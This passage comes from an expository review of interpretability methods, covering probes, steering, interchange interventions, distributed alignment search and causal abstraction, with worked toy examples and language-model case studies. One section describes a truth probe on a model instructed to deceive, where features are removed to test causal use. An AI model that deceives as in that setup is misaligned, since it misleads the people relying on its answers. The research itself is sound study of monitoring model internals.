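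*MidSteer* (2026) proves that removing an activation's component along a steering direction is a special case of the erasure method LEACE when activations average zero and vary equally and independently in all directions. The same framework also covers edits that switch a concept instead of deleting it, by reversing the concept's correlation with the activations.

### Interchange interventions

With steering, the experimenter has to choose γ. An interchange intervention takes the size of the push from a second input. The experimenter runs the network on a *base* input and a *source* input, then gives the base activation the source's value along v:

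a' = a_base + (v·a_source − v·a_base)v

With Foch as the base and Johansson as the source, the values along v are 2 and 8. The edit adds 6 × (0.6, 0.8) to Foch's activation, which gives (5.6, 5.8). The part of the activation at right angles to v still comes from Foch.

If the network uses v for birth year, it should now complete Foch's prompt with Johansson's decade. A change to another decade would show that v affects the output, but not that the network uses it as a scale of birth years. If the output moves only part of the way toward Johansson's decade, v may capture only part of what the network uses. If the output does not change, the later layers do not use v at that position, though they may get the year from another direction or token.

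One could also replace Foch's entire activation with Johansson's. The output would probably change to the 1980s, but this would show only that something in the activation determines the decade, and that might be Johansson's name. Swapping a single direction is a more specific test.

Neuroscientists have no close equivalent. They would have to copy the part of a neural population's activity that encodes one variable from one trial into another, leaving the rest unchanged. Exciting a whole cluster of neurons with an electrode is much cruder.

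### Distributed alignment search

So far, v has come from a probe, which learned it from labels. If an interchange along v fails, the network may still use birth year along a direction that the probe missed. *Distributed alignment search* (DAS), which Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, learns the direction from the results of interventions:

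1. Start with a random direction v.
2. Perform interchanges along v for many base–source pairs.
3. Measure how far each output is from the one the source's value predicts.
4. Adjust v by gradient descent to reduce this error, without changing the network.
5. Test the final v on new pairs.

For birth year, Emneby and colleagues find a direction by minimising the squared difference between the expected decade after the interchange and the source's decade. This direction can serve as a standard for judging a probe's direction.

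Geiger and colleagues use a tiny network to show why one should look for directions and not only single neurons. The network correctly computes logical AND for every pair of inputs x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1. Its neurons are h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂ and h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂, and it outputs "true" if their sum exceeds 1.8. For the input (0, 1), the neurons are −0.34 and 0.94, which sum to 0.6, so the output is "false".

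Suppose we want to change only the first input's value inside the network, from 0 to 1. Copying h₁ from a run on (1, 1) sets h₁ to 0.60. The sum is then 1.54, and the network still outputs "false", although 1 AND 1 is true. The test fails because each neuron mixes both inputs. If we rotate the activations by 20 degrees, each new coordinate contains one input. Copying the first coordinate from the same run then sets the neurons to 0.60 and 1.28. Their sum is 1.88, and the network outputs "true".

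In larger networks, a variable may need several directions. Geiger and colleagues had to try different numbers of directions by hand. In *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu and colleagues (2023) developed a version of the method that also learns how many directions to use, and applied it to the language model Alpaca.

If distributed alignment search (DAS) finds nothing, this is better evidence that the model does not use the information than one probe's failure, although the search covers only the layers and tokens the experimenter chose. A positive result calls for more caution, because DAS optimises for the outcome that counts as success. With enough neurons to search, it can partly succeed even in an untrained network.

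### Causal abstraction

An interchange needs a prediction, and the prediction needs a hypothesis about how the network works. *Causal abstraction* states the hypothesis as a small causal model. For birth years, the model might be:

name → birth year → decade

The network implements this model if both give the same answers under matched interventions. In the small model, we keep Foch's name but set her birth year to 1984, and the answer is 8. In the network, we swap in Johansson's value along v and see whether the answer is also 8. In general,

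τ(N_edit(x)) = H_τ(edit)(τ(x))

Here N is the network, H is the small model, and τ translates the network's inputs, edits and outputs into those of H. The equation must hold for every input and every edit. Real networks rarely meet that standard, so researchers report *interchange intervention accuracy*, the share of base–source pairs for which N and H give the same answer. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) calls this approach "what-then-where". Researchers first propose an algorithm, then look for its variables in the activations.

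This method can compare rival models of how a network works. Geiger and colleagues trained a network to judge whether two pairs of objects are alike, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or in neither. A model that first checks each pair and then compares the results reached an accuracy of up to 100%. A model that only stores the identity of the first object reached about 50%, which is chance.

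A perfect score may not show what the variable represents. In a second experiment, BERT judged whether one sentence implies another that differs by a single word, with "taxi" in one and "car" in the other, for example. Geiger and colleagues found a set of 256 directions that behaved exactly like a variable for whether the first word implies the second. But they could split the set almost perfectly into one part for the first word and another for the second. The directions stored the two words, and later layers could work out the relation from them.

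The same could happen with birth year. A large set of directions might encode who the person is, and later layers might look up the decade from that. Swapping those directions would then give the right answer every time, even without a scale of years. Steering can help distinguish a scale from identities. Pushing halfway from Foch to Johansson should give the 1950s if the directions contain a scale, but there is little reason to expect that if they contain identities.

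Until recently, researchers had to write out the whole algorithm to get the predicted answers. Muratore and Mathis (*Programmable Semantic Interventions*, 2026) point out that the accuracy score depends only on the algorithm's answers, not its steps. Their method needs only a list of possible answers and a rule for how an interchange should change them. It takes the expected answers from the network's own responses to the source input. On multiple-choice tasks from a standard benchmark, the method performs about as well as DAS when both get the same data and training.

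Learning directions from the model's own answers, rather than the correct ones, matters when the model is wrong. If Llama-2 gives 1931 as the birth year of someone born in 1924, swapping its representation of that year into another prompt should produce an answer in the 1930s. Muratore and Mathis tested this with science questions and Gemma 2, a small model from Google. When the model had answered the source question wrongly, an interchange transferred its wrong answer 86% of the time if they had learned the directions from the model's own answers, and 72% if they had learned them from the correct answers. Heinzerling and Inui also fitted their directions to the years the model gave, whereas Emneby and colleagues used true birth years.

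*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) shows that erasure, steering and DAS all fit into one framework. The methods differ in which edits they make and how precisely they predict the results.

### Controls for a sound test

Almost any large edit changes a network's output, so a change alone is weak evidence. A sound test needs at least five controls:

| Control | For birth year |
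|---|---|
| Random directions | An equally large edit in a random direction should barely change the decade. |
| Wrong target | Editing the activation for someone else in the prompt should not change Foch's decade. |
| Unrelated abilities | The model should still know Foch's profession and write normal sentences. |
| Realistic size | The value along v should stay within the range found in real people. |
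| Prediction in advance | The experimenter should write down the expected decade and the criterion for success before the test. |

*Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (Liu and Chen, 2026) shows how much these controls matter. Liu and Chen trained networks to predict the motion of two colliding objects, then edited the internal state once to change an object's velocity. To pass, a network had to continue the altered motion for 12 steps without further help. They set the method and criteria in advance and required success in at least two of three newly trained networks. Two passed, and random edits of the same size failed in all three.

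Edits to an object's *position* met the basic criterion in all three networks tested, but random edits also met it, as did making no edit. The position edits also failed the wrong-object control in every network. Without these comparisons, Liu and Chen might have reported the position edits as a success.

A check of unrelated abilities should use facts with no real connection to the target, because some side effects of an edit are legitimate. Heinzerling and Inui found that pushing a person's birth year later also tended to make the model give a later year of death, as a model that understood lifespans should. But in Llama-2-7B, edits affected untargeted properties almost as consistently as targeted ones, with average rank correlations of 0.53 and 0.65 respectively. Some of these directions may encode something like "larger number" in general.

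Keeping edits realistic can be difficult. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments that multiplied a feature by as much as 15. It also shows that an interchange can create an unnatural activation from two natural ones. Suppose all natural activations lie within a circle of radius 1. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is about 1.41 from the centre and so outside the circle, even though each coordinate is normal on its own. The network's response to such an activation may reveal little about how it normally works. Grant and colleagues reduce the problem by adding a penalty for unnatural activations to the training of DAS. In a test on a 7-billion-parameter language model, the penalty did not lower accuracy.

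## Why can a probe read information that the model does not use?

Sometimes a probe predicts a variable accurately, but editing the activations along the probe's direction leaves the network's output unchanged. The network may not use the variable, or the probe may have found the wrong direction for a variable the network does use. Training optimizes a probe for accurate prediction, and the direction that predicts best is often not the one along which the variable changes the activations.

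### Weight on a channel with no signal

Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, explain the problem with two measurement channels, such as two electrodes on the scalp. Channel 1 picks up a brain signal, s, plus a strong disturbance, d, such as the heartbeat. Channel 2 picks up only the disturbance:

x₁ = s + d

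x₂ = d

The best decoder is x₁ − x₂, which equals s exactly. Its weights, 1 and −1, are equally large even though channel 2 contains nothing about the signal, because subtracting channel 2 cancels the disturbance. Someone who took large weights to show where the signal is would wrongly conclude that it is in both channels. Haufe and colleagues imagine a surgeon who relies on such weights to decide where to cut.

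The channel without the signal can even get the larger weight. In another of their examples, the average of channel 1 differs between two conditions, the average of channel 2 does not, and the noise in the two channels is correlated. Channel 1 alone has a correlation of 0.83 with the condition, and channel 2 alone has one of 0.04. The best combination reaches 0.92 and gives channel 2 twice the weight of channel 1.

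Haufe and colleagues call the decoder's weights a *filter* and contrast them with an *activation pattern*, which describes how much each channel changes with the signal. For a decoder with weights w that extracts a single quantity, one can convert the filter into the pattern:

pattern = Σw / Var(w·x)

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the channels. Suppose s has a variance of 1, d has a variance of 4, and they are independent. The channels then have variances of 5 and 4 and a covariance of 4, so

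Σw = (5 − 4, 4 − 4) = (1, 0)

The decoder's output has a variance of 1, so the pattern is also (1, 0), which correctly places the signal in channel 1 only. The filter is guaranteed to point in the same direction as the pattern only if the channels are uncorrelated and have equal variance, which is rare in brain recordings. Neuroscientists still use this conversion, for example in *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain*.

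The difference between the filter and the pattern also matters for interventions. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) points out that another linear probe can still recover the information after the filter's direction is removed from an activation, but not after the pattern's direction is removed. In the example, removing the component along (1, −1) turns both channels into d + s/2, so half of the signal stays in channel 1 and the other half moves into channel 2, which had none. Removing the component along (1, 0) leaves only d in channel 2. LEACE, the precise erasure method, also subtracts along the pattern.

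Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, tested the distinction between filters and patterns in image-recognition networks. They added known features to images, such as a timestamp on some photographs of skin cancer, and measured how each feature changed the activations. In all 13 convolutional layers of one network, on three datasets, the pattern was closer to the measured change. The filter was better at separating images with the feature from images without it, partly because it pointed away from the feature's own direction. But a pattern shows only where a variable appears in the activations, and later layers may not read it there.

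### Why quiet directions get large weights

In Haufe and colleagues' examples, the weight on the empty channel improves the decoder. Emneby and colleagues show with a short derivation that a probe can also put large weights on directions that hardly improve it.

They describe the activations by their *principal directions*, along which the activations vary without being correlated with each other. This makes it possible to work out the probe's weight on each direction separately. For one direction, let z_j be person j's activation along it and f_j the person's birth year, both shifted to average zero. Ridge regression chooses the weight w that minimises

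Σ(w·z_j − f_j)² + λw²

where λ sets the size of the penalty on large weights. At the minimum, the slope with respect to w is zero, which gives

w × (Σz_j² + λ) = Σz_j f_j

Dividing by the number of people, n, gives

w = cov / (variance + λ/n)

Here cov is the covariance between the activation and the birth year, and the variance is that of the activation. Setting λ to 0 removes the penalty and gives ordinary least squares.

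Without a penalty on large weights, a probe can give a direction a large weight just because activations vary little along it. In any finite sample, a direction unrelated to birth year will still have a little covariance with it by chance, typically about σ_z σ_f / √n, where σ_z is the standard deviation of activations along the direction, σ_f is the standard deviation of birth year, and n is the sample size. Dividing this covariance by the variance, σ_z², gives a weight of about σ_f / (σ_z √n), which grows without limit as σ_z shrinks.

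The table compares two invented directions, using the sample of 8,000 people and the penalty of 10,000 from the birth-year experiment. Birth year has a standard deviation of 1.

| Direction | Variance | Covariance with birth year | Weight without penalty | Weight with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loud, used by the network | 4 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.15 |
| Quiet, unused | 0.0001 | 0.00011 | 1.1 | 0.00009 |

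The penalty takes away a quarter of the weight on the loud direction and almost all of the weight on the quiet one.

The probe reads birth year almost entirely from the loud direction, because a typical activation along the quiet direction is only 0.01 and adds about 0.01 to the prediction. But the unpenalised probe's own direction, (0.2, 1.1), points mostly along the quiet direction. If two people differ by 4 along the loud direction, an interchange along the probe's direction changes the loud value by only about 0.13, so the network's answer hardly changes.

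### The toy transformer and the birth years

Emneby and colleagues compared three ways of finding a direction: an unpenalised probe, a ridge probe, and distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns the direction from the results of interventions. For the ridge probe, they tried a range of penalties and kept the one with the lowest intervention loss.

Emneby and colleagues ran one of their tests on a four-layer transformer that other researchers had trained on symbols from a simple random process with three hidden states. The best possible prediction of the next symbol depends on how probable each hidden state is, given the symbols so far. Emneby's team could calculate these probabilities and the correct prediction for any set of them, so they could steer the network towards chosen probabilities and compare its output with the exact correct prediction. The other test case was birth years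 in Llama-2-7B.

| Network | Method | Probe's squared error | Intervention loss | Variance along the direction | Angle to the DAS direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy transformer | No penalty | 0.00009 | 0.214 | 0.00000001 | 90° |
| | Ridge | 0.0040 | 0.0020 | 5.1 | 29° |
| | DAS | 0.0032 | 0.0019 | 9.7 | 0° |
| Llama-2-7B | No penalty | 0.07 | 13.7 | 0.02 | 85° |
| | Ridge | 0.25 | 7.1 | 3.8 | 26° |
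| | DAS | 0.69 | 6.4 | 8.3 | 0° |

On the toy transformer, the unpenalised probe's error was about 40 times smaller than the ridge probe's, but steering with it had almost no effect. On birth years, its intervention loss was 13.7, the same as with no edit. The loss is in squared decades, so the typical miss was about 3.7 decades without an edit, 2.7 with the ridge probe and 2.5 with DAS, which means that even the best direction gave only partial control.

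In Llama-2-7B, the DAS direction worked best for interventions but predicted birth years least accurately. The birth years had a variance of 1, so the errors correspond to an R² of about 0.93 for the unpenalised probe, 0.75 for ridge and 0.31 for DAS, on the data used for fitting. Choosing by R² would therefore select the unpenalised probe, whose direction was the only one of the three that had no effect in interventions.

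Testing on new people would have exposed the problem with birth years. When Emneby and colleagues held out a fifth of the data, the unpenalised probe's error rose from 0.05 to 0.38, while the ridge probe's rose from 0.27 to 0.28. But on the toy transformer, the unpenalised probe was about ten times more accurate than ridge even on held-out sequences, and it still had no effect on the output. As with brain decoders, held-out tests can't reveal that a system doesn't use a relationship if that relationship also holds in new data.

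The main result on the toy transformer can't be due to chance, because the analysis included every sequence of one to eight symbols. Some quiet directions had a small covariance with the probabilities, and without a penalty, the probe magnified it. Emneby and colleagues don't establish where that covariance came from.

Directions that do nothing individually might still matter in combination. A test of this in Llama-2-7B used DAS to search only the 100 principal directions with the most weight in the unpenalised probe, and found no combination that affected the decade. These directions account for 35% of the probe's squared weight, so the test covers only part of the probe.

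In Llama-2-7B, the ridge probe largely ignored the direction with the highest variance, which was about 6,700 times that of the ridge direction, so the probe did not succeed just by picking high-variance directions. As the ridge penalty λ grows, the probe's weights change from a filter into the activation pattern that Haufe and colleagues recommend, in which each direction's weight is proportional to its covariance with the target. In Llama-2-7B, however, the best results came before that point. As the penalty grew, the probe's direction turned towards the DAS direction and then away again.

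Emneby and colleagues recommend choosing the penalty by its effect on interventions. Gurnee and Tegmark chose theirs by accuracy on held-out data, which is sensible for prediction but doesn't select for directions the network uses. The recommendation rests on two test cases, only one of them a language model. The theory covers probes that predict a number, whereas most probes classify. It proves that unpenalised probes are prone to this failure, but doesn't guarantee that ridge regression finds the directions a network uses.

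A network can also use directions that account for little of the variation in its activations. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, studied models trained on both images and text. In one of them, Chameleon-7B, a single direction accounted for about 0.14% of the variation at one layer. Removing it lowered accuracy on written navigation problems by 27.6 percentage points but did not lower it on logical expressions.

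### The best direction for reading and the best for steering

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, provide related evidence for classification. For two classes, such as true and false answers, they considered every direction of the form

w ∝ (S + λI)⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀)

Here μ₁ and μ₀ are the average activations of the two classes, S is the within-class covariance, and I is the identity matrix. When λ is close to 0 and there is enough data, the formula gives the best linear classifier under standard assumptions. When λ is very large, it gives the difference between the averages, which is the activation pattern. In the example where the channel without the signal got twice the weight of the other, a λ of 0.1 lowers that ratio to 1.2, and a λ of 1 lowers it to 0.26.

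They tested these directions for truthfulness and sentiment in three language models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. Stronger steering usually has a larger effect on everything, so they compared directions at strengths that changed the models' predictions on neutral text by the same amount. As they had predicted, in 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept, the best direction for steering was closer to the difference between the averages than the best direction for probing was.

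The exact best direction for steering was less stable. For sentiment, steering along a direction between the two extremes had an effect 27% to 56% stronger than steering along the difference between the averages, but this advantage shrank or disappeared when the texts used for probing and steering matched. Sadeghi and Becker also calculated their directions from the formula instead of training probes, and trained probes may behave differently.

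### Matching brackets

In these experiments, the networks responded to the variable, but more strongly along some of the directions that could predict it than along others. Other experiments test whether a network uses a decodable variable at all. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained small transformers on strings of nested brackets, for which they could calculate every relevant variable.

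In the string ([{}]), each closing bracket has to match the most recent bracket that is still open, called the *top of the stack*. *Depth* is the number of brackets still open after each symbol, here 1, 2, 3, 2, 1 and 0. *Distance* is how far apart two brackets are in the tree formed by the nested pairs. The transformers had only two layers, but they still predicted closing brackets with 98% to 100% accuracy when the opening bracket was at least ten positions earlier.

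A probe identified the top of the stack perfectly. Depth was harder to read, with an R² of 0.44 in the basic version of the task and 0.71 to 0.89 in harder versions. Distance was barely decodable. The probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.35 with the true distances, but their R² was −0.17, which is worse than always guessing the average distance.

At a closing bracket, about 98% or more of the attention in the second layer went to the matching opening bracket. In the harder versions, blocking this link lowered accuracy by 96.7 percentage points, compared with 1.4 points for blocking a random link. Removing the depth probe's directions from the residual stream had no effect in those versions. In the basic version, removing the two main distance directions had no measurable effect, while removing two random directions lowered accuracy by 19.7 points. Sharma and colleagues conclude that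 the models depend mainly on attention to the top of the stack.

That conclusion is well supported, but the evidence that the models don't use depth and distance is weaker. The probes read the residual stream after the last layer, so removing their directions there can't show whether attention used that information earlier. The comparison is also between different kinds of intervention, removing a direction and blocking attention. When Sharma and colleagues removed the direction from which a probe read the *top of the stack*, this also had a much smaller effect than blocking attention.

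A test in their appendix suggests that the models do use some of this information. Attention compares a "query" vector from the current position with a "key" vector from each earlier one. Removing the probe's directions from the queries and keys lowered attention to the correct bracket by 78 to 89 percentage points. Some of this drop may be general damage, since removing eight random directions from the residual stream lowered accuracy by about 49 points. But Sharma and colleagues accept that the probe's directions help to route attention. The experiment therefore does not show that depth and distance have no role.

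### Counting objects

A network can also use information that a probe can hardly read. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained a vision transformer to count up to ten squares and rectangles in an image. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches, computes a vector for each one, and produces its answer from an extra vector, the *CLS token*. Huang and Chang trained probes to read the count at each layer, and copied activations between images to see whether the answer changed.

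| Activation | Layers | Probe's accuracy for the count | Does copying it change the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch with an object | middle | low to moderate | yes |
| Patch with an object | final | over 90% | no |
| CLS token | middle | over 90% | no |
| CLS token | final | over 90% | yes |

The result for patches in the middle layers is the most surprising. For example, Huang and Chang copied a square's activation from an image that also contained a rectangle into an image that contained only the square. The network's answer changed from 1 to 2. The square was identical in both images, so its activation must have contained information about the rest of the first image.

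It was not an accurate count, though. When they copied the rectangle's activation from an image with four objects into one with only the rectangle, the answer rose to 2 instead of 4. The probes' poor scores fit this result, but they may also be partly due to having only about 750 training images for a probe on activations with 768 entries.

Huang and Chang suggest that the middle layers are still moving information from the patches to the CLS token. The CLS token already contains a readable count, but copying the token has little effect because the patches of the original image keep adding information to it. By the final layers, every patch contains a readable count, but it arrives too late to affect the answer. Huang and Chang call this explanation preliminary. If it is right, a probe's accuracy shows where information has accumulated, which may be well before or well after the point where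 changing it affects the answer.

### Taking a truth probe apart

A probe's direction can also combine parts that affect the model's output with parts that don't. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) separates these parts with a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that learns to rewrite each of the model's activation vectors as a sum of a few "features" from a large dictionary. Each feature has a fixed direction, *d*, and a strength, *f*, that varies with the input. Like a single neuron, each feature adds to the probe's score, and the amount it adds is *f* × (*w*·*d*), where *w* is the probe's weight vector.

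They used a dictionary of 16,384 features for Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a model from Google. The model judged factual statements "True" or "False" under instructions to deceive, and the probe separated true statements from false ones with an AUC of 0.98. Tiwari and colleagues ranked the features by their alignment with the probe (the size of *w*·*d*), and again by how sensitive the model's answer was to small changes in each feature. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both lists, though chance would give fewer than one. They then removed groups of 16 features:

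| What they removed | Answers that changed | Relative shift in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| The 16 features that contributed most to the probe's score | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| 16 features ranked high for both alignment and sensitivity | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| The 16 features most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| The 16 features to which the answer was most sensitive | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| 16 random features | 0.8% | 0.00 |

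The features most aligned with the probe shifted the probe's score about three times as much as those ranked high on both lists, but changed only half as many answers. However, removing the probe's entire direction changed 18.1% of the answers, so the direction does affect the output.

Judging a feature's importance by alignment alone is a mistake because it ignores how active the feature is. A feature with an alignment of 0.9 and an activation of 0.1 contributes 0.09 to the probe's score, while one with an alignment of 0.3 and an activation of 5 contributes 1.5. When Tiwari and colleagues took activation into account, removing the 16 features they selected changed almost as many answers as removing the whole direction. Haufe and colleagues had warned against much the same error, treating the size of a weight as a measure of the underlying signal.

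The gap between the groups also narrowed when Tiwari and colleagues ranked the features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half. Features that ranked high on both lists then changed 12.2% of the answers, while features that ranked high only for the probe changed 8.5%. The study covers only one main model, layer and dictionary.

Tiwari and colleagues' result for another kind of probe supports the concern about penalties. They trained logistic-regression classifiers with different penalties, and all were at least 98% accurate on their training data. But the 30 most important features for the unpenalised probe and for the most heavily penalised one hardly overlapped (0.07 on a scale where 1 means identical lists). Many different directions could separate the statements almost perfectly, so high accuracy was little evidence of which features mattered.

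### Telling the causes apart

At least four causes can explain why a probe succeeds and an edit along its direction fails:

| Cause | Example | A useful check |
|---|---|---|
| Leftovers of the input | A word's identity, still present in a late layer | Train the same probe on the starting vectors |
| By-products of other computation | The count in object patches in the final layers | Intervene in every layer and at other positions |
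| Correlated variables | Ripeness, read from a response to redness | Vary one property while holding the other fixed |
| A badly fitted probe | Birth year, read without a penalty | Vary the penalty, or learn a direction from interventions |

Leftovers and by-products of earlier computation often stay in the residual stream because training rewards only good predictions, and removing information that no later layer uses would do little to improve them. *Representation Without Control* (2026) calls such representations "epiphenomenal", meaning that a probe can read them from the activations but they have no causal connection to the output.

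The case of a badly fitted probe is different because the model does use the variable. Someone who tested only the unpenalised probe on Llama-2-7B would wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use its representation of birth year.

The same result can have more than one explanation. Depth in the bracket models could be a by-product, or attention could have used it before the layer where Sharma and colleagues removed it. Their depth probe also had only a light penalty, so its weights may have pointed along directions in which the activations vary little, and which reveal little about how the models use depth. To distinguish these explanations, one could erase depth with LEACE before the second layer's attention, check that no new linear probe can read it, and test whether attention still finds the right bracket.

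Sometimes a model uses one direction for many things at once. Zhang and colleagues found such a direction in BAGEL, a model that both interprets and generates images. A probe restricted to a single direction in the part of the model that interprets images was 73% accurate, but removing that direction did not selectively harm spatial reasoning. Removing up to 32 directions reduced performance on logical tasks at least as much as on spatial ones. The researchers conclude that this part of the model contains spatial information, but mixed with information that other tasks need.

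The test may also be unable to detect an effect. In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), a linear probe identified with perfect accuracy whether statements were true, but small pushes along the probe's direction had no consistent effect on how often two trained models answered truthfully. One model never answered truthfully in that setting before the pushes, so the experiment could only have detected an increase in that model's truthful answers.

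## When do interventions give the wrong answer?

An edit can change a network's output through a route the network doesn't normally use, which makes a variable look used when it isn't. An edit can also fail to change the output because other parts of the network compensate, so a variable the network does use looks unused. Researchers have found both errors in language models, though they disagree about how to describe some cases.

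### A pathway that is normally silent

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, explain the first error with a network of three hidden neurons. The network takes a number x, sets its neurons to (x, 0, x), and outputs

y = 0×h₁ + 2×h₂ + 1×h₃

The output is therefore always x. The neuron h₁ is *disconnected* because it varies with the input but affects nothing. The neuron h₂ is *dormant* because it would affect the output but is 0 for every input. Only h₃ carries the input to the output.

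Suppose the base input is 1 and the source input is 5. If a direction carries the input, an interchange along it should change the output from 1 to 5.

| Direction of the swap | Neurons afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
| No swap | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₁ | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₂ | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₃ | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Halfway between h₁ and h₂ | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The direction in the last row is v = (1, 1, 0)/√2. The two inputs differ by 4/√2 along v, and all of this difference comes from h₁. But the edit adds 4/√2 times v, which is (2, 2, 0), so it also sets h₂ to 2 and raises the output by 4. One couldn't tell this swap from a swap of h₃ by the output alone.

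Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in the language model GPT-2 Small. Given a text like "Mary and John went out, and John gave a book to", the model correctly continues with "Mary", the name that occurs only once. Wang and colleagues had already traced how it does this. Attention heads in layers 7 and 8 write information to the residual stream about whether the repeated name came first or second, and heads in layers 9 to 11 use that information to copy the other name. The MLP in layer 8 comes between the two groups but seemed to contribute very little.

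Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find two directions for the order of the names, one in the activations of this MLP's neurons and one in the residual stream just after the MLP. The MLP has 3,072 neurons but writes to a residual stream with 768 entries, so at least three quarters of the dimensions of its activations have no effect on anything later. The table gives the share of the model's preference for the right name (in log-odds) that each swap removed. A share above 100% means that the model preferred the wrong name on average after the swap.

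| What they swapped | MLP neurons | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The direction that DAS found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The entire activation | −8% | 123.6% |

(In the residual stream, "disconnected" means that the three main heads that copy the name don't read it.)

If the MLP passed on the order of the names, swapping its entire activation should have transferred that order too. Instead, the swap slightly strengthened the right answer. The MLP might contain two signals about the order that normally cancel out, and a swap along one direction would change only one of them. Makelov and colleagues think this is unlikely, because they could find a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers. The effect evidently doesn't depend on anything the MLP has learned. They expect to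 find such a direction in any unused MLP between two components that communicate through the residual stream.

### Is it an illusion?

Makelov and colleagues call this an "interpretability illusion". Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the label in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. Their main objection is that h₃, the neuron that obviously carries the signal in the toy network, fails the same test. Only the combination 2h₂ + h₃ affects the output, and the part of the h₃ direction that lies along this combination is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Swapping along that part alone raises the output from 1 to 1.8, not to 5.

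The supposedly illusory direction does slightly better, with an output of 2.6. In their experiments, Makelov and colleagues rescaled the remaining part to length 1 before swapping. Doing the same in the toy network would give an output of 5 for both directions. Either way, the test can't distinguish the real direction from the illusory one in the example meant to illustrate the difference.

Wu and colleagues explain that a real signal will usually vary partly along directions that have no effect on later layers, since nothing prevents earlier layers from using them. Makelov and colleagues grant that the labels in the toy network are arbitrary, because rotating the hidden layer makes the "illusory" direction the one that carries the signal. They think a transformer is different because its MLPs and attention heads do different jobs, and a similar rotation would have to mix an MLP's neurons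 with the residual stream.

The two groups also disagree about how large the effect in GPT-2 was. The swap in the MLP changed the model's answer only 4.2% of the time, compared with 74.8% for the swap in the residual stream, and Wu and colleagues treat 4.2% as a null result. They point out that a model whose probability for the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025 has lost half of its preference without changing its answer. Makelov and colleagues had argued in their original paper that such a shift still matters, because several components often contribute to the same task and three shifts of about 50% would together change the answer.

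Makelov and colleagues also found directions in GPT-2 XL that made it put the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and these too stopped working without their disconnected part. This evidence is weaker because they learned each direction from a single pair of facts and didn't test it on others. The result may show only that some edit can make the model return the source's answer.

Wu and colleagues disagree little with Makelov and colleagues on the practical question. They repeated the main experiment and got nearly the same results, and neither group thinks that GPT-2's MLP normally carries the order of the names. Makelov and colleagues recommend searching for the direction in the residual stream, because everything the model has computed at a token position passes through it. They recommend then checking which components write to the direction and which read it.

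### Why unnatural activations prove less

No input to the toy network sets h₂ to 2, and training doesn't ensure that a network behaves sensibly in states it never enters. Grant and colleagues use the term *hidden pathway* for any neuron, direction or circuit that is inactive on natural inputs of a given kind but affects behaviour during an intervention. An edit that leaves the natural range is harmless if it only adds something that has no effect on later layers, but an edit that activates a hidden pathway can give a misleading result.

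Checking the size of the edit along v doesn't reveal this. In the last row of the toy example, the value along v after the swap is 5/√2, the same as for the source input. Only its combination with the other neurons is unnatural, so detecting the problem requires comparing the whole activation with natural ones.

Even natural-looking activations can mislead. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, describe edits that connect two directions which are both active in normal use but have nothing to do with each other. This is easiest with a version of DAS that allows more general linear maps than rotations. The swap can then read one direction, r, and write along another, w:

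a' = a_base + (r·a_source − r·a_base)w, where r·w = 1

In an ordinary interchange, r and w are both v. Suppose instead that r = (1, 0) and w = (1, 5), where the first entry of an activation is −1 for a male subject and 1 for a female one, and the second entry pushes the model towards a plural verb. Swapping from a sentence about a woman into one about a man then adds 2 × (1, 5) = (2, 10). This changes both the gender and the verb, but the connection between them comes from the map rather than the network.

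Sutter and colleagues trained a map of this kind on the language model Pythia-1B to make a subject's gender control whether the next verb is singular or plural. English has no such rule, yet the swaps strongly shifted the model's verbs in new sentences.

Sutter and colleagues also tested a plausible hypothesis from a benchmark for interpretability methods. When Llama-3.1-8B adds 27 and 64, it might use a variable that records whether to carry a one. If so, swapping in "no carry" from 18 + 11 should change the answer from 91 to 81. The swap failed when they used a rotation to locate the variable, but worked when they used a slightly more general map. Yet when they removed the two directions that map used, the model still got 98.8% of sums right, compared with 99.1% before.

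They also moved activations to many points in the plane of those two directions and recorded the model's answers. Activations for sums with and without a carry differed along one diagonal of the plane, while the answers changed along the other. They then did the same for a rule the model does follow, that singular subjects take singular verbs. Each sentence's activation already lay in the region that produces its own verb form. This check is useful for any interchange, because if the model uses a variable, the unmodified activations should already lie where they produce the matching outputs.

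### Compensation and spare copies

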